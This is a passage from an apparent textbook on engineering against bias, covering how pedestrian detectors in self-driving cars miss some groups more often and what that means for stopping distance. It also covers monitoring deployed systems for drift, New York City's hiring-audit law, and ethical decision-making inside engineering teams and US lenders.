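When software controls a machine, a gap in performance between groups can injure people. A car that detects children later than adults also brakes later for them, because planning and braking depend on what the detector finds. At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres a second, so if it detects a child 0.3 seconds later, it travels about 4.2 metres further before braking.

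How much harm those metres do depends on how many the car had to spare. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $a$ its deceleration, $t$ the delay and $d$ the distance to the pedestrian when the brakes would have come on without it. If the car can't stop in time, it hits the pedestrian at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(d - vt)}$$

Suppose the pedestrian is 13 metres away and the car slows by 8 metres per second every second, as a car with good tyres can on a dry road. The car needs 12.1 metres to stop, so without the delay it stops just short of the pedestrian. The delay leaves it only 8.8 metres to brake, and it hits the pedestrian at 26 km/h. If the pedestrian had been 30 metres away, the car would have stopped in time even with the delay. The risk of death rises steeply with impact speed. An older person is also more likely than a younger one to die at the same speed, so their risks can differ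 even if the car detects both equally well.

### From the sensor to the brakes

A self-driving system passes information along a chain, and a team can test each link separately.

| Link | How a group can fare worse | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dark clothing gives little contrast at night, and a child fills few pixels | Contrast, pixels and laser returns per person at fixed distances |
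| Detector | It misses people unlike those in its training images | Share of people missed, and distance at first detection |
| Tracker | It loses people whom the detector finds only now and then | Time until it follows a person steadily, and error in their speed |
| Planner | It predicts a wheelchair user's path badly, or yields less often | Time of the decision to brake, and space left |
| Brake | The software demands more certainty than it has about some people | Speed at impact with a dummy on a test track |

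The tracker can turn a moderate gap in detection into a long delay. Suppose it needs three detections in a row before it treats something as a person, and it receives ten images a second. If the detector finds the person in a share $p$ of images, the average wait, in images, is

$$\frac{1-p^3}{(1-p)\,p^3}$$

That comes to 3.7 images for adults, whom the detector finds 90% of the time, and 6.4 for children, whom it finds 70% of the time. The difference is 0.27 seconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 3.7 metres. The formula assumes that the detector's result in each image is independent of the others. In practice, a person's clothing and background hardly change from one image to the next, so a detector may miss the same child many times in a row.

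Adegoke (2024), in *How Engineers Can Prevent Bias in AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, suggests adding fairness to quality function deployment, a method that scores how strongly each part of a product affects each customer need. He would give the camera 10 out of 10 for fairness and the steering and brakes a low score. A low score is right for the hardware, which stops the car equally hard for everyone, but not for the software setting for how sure the system must be before it brakes.

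### Early studies of pedestrian detectors

Most of the evidence concerns the detector alone. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled the people in a standard set of photographs as children or adults and found that all 24 leading methods missed children more often than adults. The differences between men and women were not significant.

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians in BDD100K, a large collection of American street images. A detector draws a box around each person, and researchers score the box by dividing its area of overlap with the correct box by the total area the two cover. A correctly sized box shifted sideways by a fifth of its width scores 0.67.

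When the researchers required a score of 0.75, eight models averaged 67.1% precision for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. At a required score of only 0.5, the figures were 92.0% and 91.4%. The models therefore detected both groups about equally often but drew less exact boxes around darker-skinned people. A car can brake for someone whose box is slightly off, but a badly placed box can distort the car's estimate of how far away the person is.

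The test images contained only 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the result for that group could be off by 17 points, more than the gap itself, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people.

### Eight detectors and two versions of one paper

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) reported the fullest test by age, sex and skin tone in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. They ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets, and labelled the people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. They later revised the paper and retitled it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The revised version used the same images and labels, but no longer found that people with dark skin were at more risk.

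| Average share missed by the eight detectors | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 46.6% | 43.9% |
| Adults | 26.9% | about 24% |
| Darker-skinned people | 38.6% | 25.9% (dry weather) |
| Lighter-skinned people | 31.1% | 25.5% (dry weather) |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, had produced nearly all of the original skin-tone gap. In the first version, YOLOX missed 38.8% of darker-skinned people and 8.1% of lighter-skinned people, and RetinaNet's results were similar. In the revised version, YOLOX missed 3.5% of darker-skinned people and 4.2% of lighter-skinned people in dry weather. The average gap was under one percentage point in both weather conditions and at all three levels of image contrast.

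In the results for children, the four detectors designed for pedestrians have identical figures in both versions, while all four general-purpose detectors, including YOLOX and RetinaNet, improved in the later one. The original gap therefore probably came from how the researchers first ran or scored the general-purpose detectors. The researchers have since replaced the 7.5-point skin-tone gap reported in the first version.

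The age gap persisted in both versions for every detector. Li and colleagues attribute it mainly to size, since children fill fewer pixels and detectors miss small objects more often. To find the cause, an engineer should compare children with adults who are equally tall in the image. To judge the danger, the engineer should compare children and adults at the same distance, because a car has to stop for a child 20 metres away regardless of why the child is hard to detect.

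The detectors missed more people at night than by day. In the first version, the miss rate rose from 22% by day to 42% at night for adults, and from 44% to 68% for children. The detectors also missed women more often than men at night, by 3.5 percentage points, but not by day. These figures include the general-purpose detectors whose results later changed, so their exact size is doubtful. But the four pedestrian detectors also missed more people at night, and three of them missed women 5 to 6 points more often than men.

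The average age gap in the pedestrian detectors was 21 points in both wet and dry weather. The revised version reports that three of the detectors no longer had a significant gap in rain, and suggests that rain may reduce bias. A better explanation is that too few children were tested in rain to tell whether the gap had changed. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a group of about 20.

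### Newer detectors, posture and wheelchairs

Later work has examined how pedestrians' poses affect detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors did worse on people who were seen from the side, had straight arms or stood with their legs together. Someone about to cross the road often looks like this from an approaching car.

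Hidden legs raised miss rates more than a hidden head did. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the eight detectors, had a miss rate 9.6 points higher when the right knee was out of sight. Miss rates also depended heavily on the threshold. As the researchers raised it from 0 to 0.75, Cascade R-CNN's overall miss rate went from 1% to 11%, and that of another detector, ALFNet, went from 7% to 61%. A team therefore has to test at the threshold its vehicle will use.

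*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found only small differences by skin tone in how often YOLO11 detected people, with slightly better results for darker skin. The test used general photographs, many of them easier than a street at night. Together with the revised results above, this makes a large skin-tone gap in current detectors seem unlikely, but it doesn't show whether there is one in the dark, low-contrast scenes.

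There is much less evidence about wheelchair users, because most road datasets don't label them. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 17,000 indoor images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 images to test whether models can distinguish types of wheelchair, so that a self-driving vehicle can accommodate its passenger. The models did well on clear images but badly on strongly blurred ones. Neither dataset can show whether a moving car detects a wheelchair user at a crossing.

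### Tests of whole cars

Studies of still images can't show how a vehicle on sale would behave. A detector that misses a child in one image may detect the child half a second later, once the child is closer. Many self-driving vehicles also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark. They run private software trained on far more data than the research detectors were. The other sensors may close a gap in the camera's results, or the gap may remain if the software gives the most weight to the camera.

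Track tests cover the whole system, from sensing to braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports how much each car slowed, on average, before reaching the dummy. These are the results with low beams.

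| Car | Added road lighting | Black clothing | Black with reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, a pattern similar to the one on road workers' clothing. Clothing isn't a protected attribute, but these two cars protected road workers worse because of the clothing they wore for safety. The Subaru's results show that the technology of 2023 could solve the problem.

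Newer cars do better on average. *Fact Sheet* (2025), from the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, reports tests of 2024 and 2025 models at the same speed. At night, these cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs, up from none in 2019. AAA also found that high-visibility clothing had mixed effects at night, and sometimes the car lost track of the dummy completely. The test covered only four vehicles, according to WTOP's *Technology in newer cars is making it a lot safer* (2025), and used only an adult dummy, so the improvement may not extend to children.

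### What fleet records can show

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. The UK Government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles that its cars drove in the United States without a human driver. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. The consultation paper does not break this figure down by age, skin tone or disability.

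A 92% overall drop in pedestrian injuries still limits how badly a large group can have fared. Suppose children make up 15% of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure on those roads. Even if every remaining injury were to a child, children's risk would have fallen by 47%. But if wheelchair users make up 1%, their risk could have doubled while everyone else's fell by 94%, and the total would still be down 92%. Until operators publish who was hurt, fleet records therefore offer some reassurance about large groups but very little information about small ones.

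### Planners and robots that use language models

Some researchers now use general language models to make driving decisions, which adds a second source of bias after detection. In US studies, human drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians, who wait about 32% longer to cross. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do the same. The team wrote descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes where someone was about to cross, added a detail about the person, and asked the models whether the car should stop.

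Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped 92% of the time when the text gave no gender, 61% when the pedestrian was a woman and only 10% when the pedestrian was "paralysed". Llama-3.1 stopped 95% of the time for "paralysed" pedestrians and at least 99.6% for every other disability description. It is odd to describe a paralysed person as about to walk across a road, so a model may predict that the person won't move. That would explain part of the drop, but a car should still stop. For GPT-4o, most of the differences were not statistically significant, and some of the significant ones were only half a percentage point.

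The researchers also tested models that read images. These models often failed to stop even when they had answered that the pedestrian meant to cross and the car needed to stop. One stopped only about 1% of the time. Such a model can't drive, so differences among its few stops are weak evidence about bias. All these tests used text or single images, and no model controlled a car.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues asked language models to make decisions for robots, such as how close to come to a person, what facial expression to show and whom to rescue or help at home. The models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy but not people described as "able-bodied", and some accepted instructions to take away a person's mobility aid. In a 2022 study, Hundt and others found that an earlier robot program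 identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of other people. Hundt and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks in that study were far from what robots usually do with people.

The models of 2024 are out of date, so a team should repeat such tests on its own robot. A team with a hospital delivery robot could send it down the same corridor past someone standing, someone in a wheelchair and someone with a walking frame, and record when it slows and how close it comes to each person. Many floor robots scan a single horizontal slice near the ground, where a walking frame appears as four thin tubes. The team could then give the robot the same errand with different descriptions of the patient and compare what it does. A separate safety system should limit the robot's speed and force regardless of the language model's output.

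### A test plan for a vehicle

A plan for a car might combine these conditions.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Body size and age | child of six, small adult, large adult, stooping older adult |
| Mobility aid | none, walking frame, manual wheelchair, powered wheelchair |
| Clothing | black, white, reflective strips, long coat that hides the legs |
| Skin tone | lighter, darker |
| Light | day, lit street at night, unlit road |
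| Distance | 15, 25, 40 and 60 metres |

The 1,536 combinations are too many to run on a test track, but about 20 well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings at least once. A plan built on pairs can miss problems that occur only when three conditions combine, so the team should add the combinations it has most reason to worry about, such as a wheelchair user in dark clothing on an unlit road. Dummies show little skin, so to test for skin tone the team can record volunteers from a parked car and run the recordings through the detector.

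Simulation can cover the other combinations and cases too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from behind a van. But a simulated wheelchair may be easier to detect than a real one, which is why Li and colleagues avoided artificial images. The team should recreate some of its track runs in the simulator and check that the car first detects the person at about the same distance in both.

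The acceptance limit should come from the stopping distance. If the car takes 0.8 seconds from first detection to full braking, at 50 km/h it needs

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 11.1 + 12.1 = 23.2 \text{ metres}$$

The system must therefore detect people in every group from at least 23 metres away in, say, 99% of runs. Demonstrating this takes about 300 runs without a failure. If the car detects wheelchair users on unlit roads from only 18 metres away, it will hit them at 33 km/h. A minimum detection distance is better than a maximum gap between groups, because a team could close a gap by making the car worse at detecting adults.

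### Corrections

The obvious first step is to add training images of the people the detector misses. Counting the images of them already in a dataset can be hard. *InsightBoard* (2026) demonstrated a tool for checking results by group during training on a sample of BDD100K in which nearly two-thirds of people had no known skin tone. Giving existing images more weight can also help. When Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of darker-skinned people, precision at the strict setting rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, leaving a gap of about 5 points.

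If the camera doesn't capture enough of a person, training can't recover what is missing. A sharper camera gives a distant child more pixels, and a thermal camera detects body heat in the dark. Better lighting also helps and costs less. In the IIHS tests on an unlit road, switching to high beams increased the Honda's speed reduction for the dummy in black from 0% to 40%, and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

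If a car brakes at a lower detection confidence, it will miss fewer people, but it will sometimes brake for a shadow, and the driver behind may hit it. For planners that use language models, Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal details from the scene description. Their model-generated descriptions included the pedestrian's gender 258 times, although the researchers hadn't requested it. Any such filter must still keep details that affect safety, such as whether the person is a child or uses a wheelchair.

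Driving more slowly makes everyone outside the car safer, even if nobody knows why the detector fails, though trips take a little longer. In the example at the start of this section, a car travelling at 30 km/h could lose a full second before braking and still stop within 13 metres. The car that detects wheelchair users from 18 metres would have to keep to about 42 km/h on unlit roads.

### What vehicle safety rules require

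In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the requirements: a manufacturer must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, present its evidence in a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after release. The summary does not mention separate safety results for different groups of people. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A regulator could reasonably argue that such a driver notices wheelchair users as well as anyone else, but a manufacturer could try to meet the standard with a good average across all road users.

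The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap, because it leaves cars mostly to vehicle approval law and Article 10 doesn't apply to them directly.

Britain came closer to an explicit duty. Cycling UK's *Self-driving vehicles* warned that better safety for people in cars could hide greater danger to pedestrians, cyclists, children, and older and disabled people. In response, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended that ministers consider equality before they authorise a vehicle. In 2024 the government promised a safety principle on equality and fairness, according to PACTS (2024), a road safety charity. The June 2026 consultation, which closed on 9 September, bases its draft principles mainly on driving behaviours such as anticipating hazards and interacting with other road users, which do not include equal protection.

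Some tests already separate people by size. The standard IIHS test uses a child dummy and an adult dummy, though both wear a black shirt and blue trousers. Adding a wheelchair user and reflective clothing would require new dummies and more track time, but no new kind of regulation.

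## Monitoring a system after release

A system that passes every test before release can become biased later, even if its engineers change nothing. The tests cover one version of the system, used on one set of people by staff with certain habits, and any of these can change.

### How a fair system becomes unfair

The people a system makes decisions about often change first. The lender in the loan example might start taking applications through a price-comparison site that brings in many young people with short credit histories. If the model saw few such people in training, it will make more mistakes about them, and the gap in error rates between age groups will grow.

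A system's decisions can also distort the data that its next version learns from, which engineers call a feedback loop. Suppose 10% of benefit claims are fraudulent in each of two districts, but because of old records an agency inspects 300 claims in the first district and 100 in the second. Inspectors find 30 frauds in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on these counts will again assign three-quarters of the inspections to the first district, even though fraud is equally common in both. The agency can break the loop by dividing the frauds found by the inspections made, which gives 10% in both districts. It should also pick some claims at random, because the rates are comparable only if inspectors choose claims in the same way in both districts.

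Engineers can also easily miss it when staff start to override the system more often for one group than for another, or when a supplier changes a model that the company rents.

### What to log, and how to work without outcomes

For each decision, the team should log the time, the inputs, the versions of the model and prompt, the score, the threshold, the recommendation, the final decision and who made it. It should add a code that links the decision to the separate file of group data.

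Engineers can check some figures the same day, such as each group's selection rate, range of scores, share of blank inputs and share of overridden recommendations. These figures can show that something has changed, but not whether the system is still accurate. Measuring accuracy requires true outcomes, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan defaults. The lender can use an early sign, such as a missed payment in the first three months, once it has checked on older loans that the sign predicts default about equally well in each group. It should also compare loans of the same age. If most of one group's loans are new, that group's default rate will look low because the borrowers haven't had time to default.

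A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. To find out, it can continue to approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would reject, as it may have done to collect its training data. If that is too risky, experienced staff can judge a sample of rejected applications without seeing the model's scores.

### False alarms with 50 applicants a week

Suppose an employer's system is fair. Every week 50 people from group A and 50 from group B apply, and each has a 50% chance of selection. The employer sets an alert for any week in which an impact ratio falls below 0.8. Selecting 28 people from A and 22 from B would be unremarkable, but it gives B a ratio of 0.79 and triggers the alert. Chance alone will put B's ratio below 0.8 in about 13% of weeks and A's in another 13%, so the alert will go off about once a month and staff will soon ignore it.

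One remedy is to pool four weeks of data, which cuts the chance of a false alarm about B to 1.3% per period. Another is to set control limits, which are wide enough that chance rarely crosses them. The standard deviation of the weekly gap in selection rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} = 0.10$$

or 10 percentage points. A common limit is three standard deviations, here 30 points, but a real gap of 15 points would seldom cross it. A running total, known as a CUSUM chart, picks up smaller gaps that persist. If $g_t$ is A's lead over B in week $t$, in points, the total is

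$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + g_t - 7.5)$$

and the employer investigates when it reaches 30. The 7.5 is half of the 15-point gap that the employer wants to catch. If A leads by 12, 20, 4, 22 and 18 points in five successive weeks, the total goes from 4.5 to 17, 13.5, 28 and 38.5, and the alert goes off in the fifth week, although no single week came near 30 points.

The table compares the rules if B's true selection rate falls from 50% to 35%.

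| Alert rule | False alarms about B while the system is fair | Time to notice the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio below 0.8 in one week | about one week in eight | 1 or 2 weeks |
| Ratio below 0.8 over four weeks | about once in 6 years | usually within 8 weeks |
| Gap of 30 points in one week | about once in 11 years | about 13 weeks |
| Running total of 30 points | about once in 9 years | about 5 weeks |

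These figures are for one group applying for one job. A company that watches six groups in each of 20 jobs keeps 120 running totals and should expect about 13 false alarms a year. An alert should therefore lead to a check before anyone switches the system off.

### Language models that change under the same name

A team that rents a language model may not know when the model changes. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same bias test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests to models from five providers. In each request, a model read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founder's name and university varied while the pitch stayed the same.

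The main measure was the extra money for founders who had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua instead of the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Education is not a protected attribute, and investors might be able to justify the preference. Facchini chose this preference because it is large and appears in all the models, so it is a good test of how long an audit result stays true.

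By September 2026, the makers of two of the four original models had retired them, and a hosting platform had withdrawn a third. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. With identical prompts, its premium for elite universities had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, and its preference for French names over White American ones had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured had changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). But no single change was significant when the 36 founder names were treated as the sample instead of the thousands of requests. The 2025 records also lack the name of the model that answered, so nobody can tell what caused the change.

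The newer models differed from their predecessors at all four original providers. DeepSeek's old model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its new model did so 33 points more often. But among funded founders, the gap in the amount shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at amounts would have reported an improvement. The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch, and in 33 of 36 combinations of six models and six pitches after correction for multiple tests.

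The study's main weakness is that it repeated each 2026 test only once. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks under the same model name. That is a bigger change than GPT-4.1's fall from 0.47 to 0.37 over a year. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved in the same five weeks, but it had changed almost as much within a single run, so some of the apparent drift may be ordinary instability. GPT-4.1's premium barely changed between September and October 2026, which makes its one-year change more believable.

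Facchini also read the contracts and documentation of the five providers and the hosting platform. No contract guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes. The notice periods in the documentation range from none to six months, and OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model although their policy was six. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this change in a changelog, but customers could not have learned of it from the model's responses.

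The paper proposes that providers identify the exact model version in every response and announce changes in advance. Customers would use fixed versions, log which version produced each response, and keep the exact prompt and scoring rules. They would repeat the audit when a provider announces a retirement or redirect, or when the recorded version changes, rather than on a set date. A regulator could also require tests of a provider's successive models for the same bias, since it may persist from one model to the next.

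Version records would show when a model has been replaced, but Claude's result changed under the same version name, so a team should also repeat a fixed test on a schedule. If the team sends 500 requests each time, the margin of error on a change in such a premium is about 0.25 standard deviations, so the test will detect only large changes. With Facchini's 5,400 requests, the margin is about 0.07. The team must also keep the wording and the order of candidates the same, because Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured.

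### People who review recommendations

Companies often rely on human reviewers to catch a system's mistakes, but the doctors in the health-care study did little to correct the algorithm's scores. Reviewers can also add bias at a point nobody monitors. Facchini cites research by Mejia and Parker on ride-hailing platforms that had changed what drivers could see about a passenger before accepting a trip. Earlier studies had found that drivers discriminated when accepting trips. After the change, drivers discriminated by cancelling trips they had accepted instead.

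Suppose a hiring system recommends 100 of 200 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, so the impact ratio is 1. Recruiters then turn down 10 of the recommended applicants from A and 25 from B, and interview 15 applicants from A and 5 from B whom the system had rejected. As a result, 105 people from A and 80 from B get interviews, and the ratio falls to 0.76. A team that monitors only the model would miss this change, so teams should also count how many recommendations and rejections recruiters override in each group.

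Unequal overrides may be justified, for example if the model keeps missing a required licence that fewer people in B hold. Recruiters should record a reason for each override, and a second person can judge a sample of the files with the names removed. The team can also hide the recommendation in a random share of cases. If recruiters' decisions hardly differ between groups when the recommendation is hidden but do differ when it is shown, it is influencing them unfairly. If recruiters almost never disagree with the system, their review adds little protection.

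### New York City's yearly audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known attempt to make employers check hiring software regularly. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains the requirements. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary with selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The auditor may not estimate anyone's race, and may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although discrimination law may.

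An employer also has a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies. The law covers software that the employer relies on alone, weighs more than any other factor, or uses to overrule other conclusions. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, found only 13 different audit reports. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the employer may have decided that its tool is exempt. Of the 386 impact ratios in those reports, 96% were above 0.8, but employers with worse results had a reason not to publish.

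*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and in 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If all those applicants belonged to whichever group was being assessed, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants.

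Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of the follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the first audit. Some companies replaced the old report with the new one. Without a version number for the tool, the researchers couldn't tell whether a changed ratio meant the software had changed.

The city did little to enforce the law in its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set. Fines can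 reach $1,500 per violation per day.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for DCI Consulting, which carries out the bias audits the law requires, that the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. The department refused to study why so few people complain, to look for violations that nobody has reported, or to fully investigate the ones the comptroller had found. This may be changing under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

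Better enforcement would produce more reports, but a yearly audit would still be a poor way to detect a new problem, because a tool could become biased a week after its audit and stay in use for most of a year before the next one. A yearly audit is better suited to checking whether the company's own monitoring works. For that, the auditor would need to see the alerts, the version history and what staff did about each alert.

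### Complaints, appeals and incidents

Applicants sometimes notice a fault before any alert goes off, such as a video interview that doesn't work with a screen reader. But few complaints may only mean that complaining is hard. One of the comptroller's test callers was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. A company can test its own process the same way, by filing a few complaints and timing how long they take to reach an engineer.

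Appeals are easier to count but harder to interpret. Suppose 20 of 100 appeals from group A succeed, and 20 of 40 from group B. The system may be making more mistakes about B, or people in B may appeal only when they have a very strong case. Reviewing a random sample of unappealed rejections from both groups would help distinguish these explanations. Ragnedda and Ruiu add that the time and paperwork an appeal takes are part of the system's burden on people, and that an audit should check whether people can reach someone with the power to correct a decision. They also want public bodies' contracts with suppliers to guarantee access to change logs and incident reports.

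When an alert or a complaint suggests a problem, staff need to know in advance who may do what.

| Situation | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One alert, no other evidence | Check the data and repeat the test within a week | Monitoring engineer |
| Confirmed gap, cause unknown | Stop automatic rejections and send those cases to staff | Manager responsible for the system |
| Gap began with a new version | Return to the previous version | Engineer on duty, without waiting for approval |
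| Serious harm and no safe earlier version | Stop using the system | Named senior manager |

Returning to an earlier version helps only if the new version caused the problem. If the applicants have changed, the old version may do no better, and if the company rents the model, the old version may no longer exist. The company therefore needs enough trained staff to make the decisions by hand for a while.

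The incident record should give the date the problem began, the versions involved, the people affected, the cause if known, and the change that fixed it. The date matters most to the applicants. If a faulty update went live on 3 March and the team withdrew it on 20 April, the company can use its logs to find everyone the system rejected between those dates and decide their cases again.

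## Making ethical decisions inside an organisation

A company can use logs to find out which applicants a faulty update rejected, but someone still has to persuade managers to pay for deciding those cases again. Much of the work on bias is persuasion of this kind. An engineer has to notice that a choice affects people unequally, weigh competing claims, listen to the people affected and explain a recommendation to managers who don't read code. Sometimes the engineer also has to object to a decision or refuse to carry it out.

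### Rest's four components

The psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four processes, which *Engineering Student’s Ethical Awareness and Behavior* (Bairaktarova and Woodcock, 2016) applies to engineers. Sensitivity is recognising that a situation raises a moral issue. Judgement is working out which action is right. Motivation is putting moral values ahead of other values. Character is having the courage, persistence and practical skill to act. Each can fail while the others work, as these moments from the lender's project show.

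| Component | Moment in the project | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | An engineer sees that some branches record a default after 30 days and others after 90 | The engineer treats it as untidy data and never asks who borrows from the stricter branches |
| Judgement | The team chooses between equal true positive rates and equal selection rates | The team takes the first measure in the toolkit's menu |
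| Motivation | A fairer model turns up a week before release | Everyone agrees that it is better, and everyone wants to meet the deadline |
| Character | A manager asks an engineer to leave a failed test out of the report | The engineer knows that this is wrong and does it anyway |

You and Bebeau tested students on all four components and found no correlation between competence in one and competence in another, according to *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making* (2024). Moral judgement also predicts behaviour only weakly. Pappas and Berne, in *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development*, cite reviews in which measures of moral judgement explained 10% to 15% of the variance in behaviour, a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.4. This may be partly because questionnaires about imaginary dilemmas are a crude measure. But Bairaktarova and Woodcock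 describe an experiment with a similar result, in which people with better moral judgement cheated less and held out longer, but still cheated when the temptation was large enough.

A manager therefore can't assume that whoever spots a problem will also raise it. Pappas and Berne argue that people usually stay silent at work because they have weighed the consequences of speaking, and seldom out of cowardice. If so, managers can help by making it less risky to speak. For example, objecting at a release meeting takes less courage when the chair asks each person in turn than when someone has to volunteer.

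### Inside US lenders

US law has forbidden discrimination in credit for about 50 years, so lenders have more practice at finding and reducing bias than almost anyone. Little was known about how they do this until Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations for *The Fair Lending Model*.

Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a designated fair lending team. Staff typically rate each model by how directly it affects customers, then check its inputs for protected attributes and obvious proxies. Some lenders keep colour-coded lists of inputs, with red for those that are forbidden, yellow for those that need more analysis and green for those with a clear link to credit. The riskiest models, such as those that approve loans or set prices, also get a full comparison of outcomes between groups.

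The comparison varies a good deal. One institution compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considers a model low-risk if it does not make the difference worse. This test is weak because even a bank that scored people by postcode alone could pass it.

If a model fails, most lenders look for a fairer one by removing one input at a time and retraining. With 40 inputs, this yields 40 alternatives, all similar to the original. A few firms train thousands of models with different designs and pick the fairest of those that perform within 1% to 2% of the best. Several participants thought that removing single inputs no longer works for complex models. Lenders keep doing it partly because they fear that newer methods, which use group data in training, count as disparate treatment. At some firms, lawyers have approved a compromise in which engineers use group data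 only to compare finished models.

Many lenders bar the people who build models from seeing demographic data, and some withhold the test results too. One engineer said modellers were told only that they had to change a model, without seeing the analysis that might have helped them work out how. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, in case they work out applicants' race from the results. One engineer tried to get the testers to talk to the modellers, had little success and eventually left, partly for that reason. Keeping the raw data separate is sensible because it stops anyone from slipping race into a model, but when the results are hidden as well, the people who could fix a problem have to guess what it is. Some lenders have begun to let designated members of the modelling team do the testing.

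The fair lending team can only advise. An executive may decide that a fairer model isn't worth its cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the old one. Executives also decide how much performance a fairer model may lose, mostly case by case, and several companies allowed no loss at all. One participant complained of modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, so they should be able to tolerate a smaller loss that would narrow a gap between groups.

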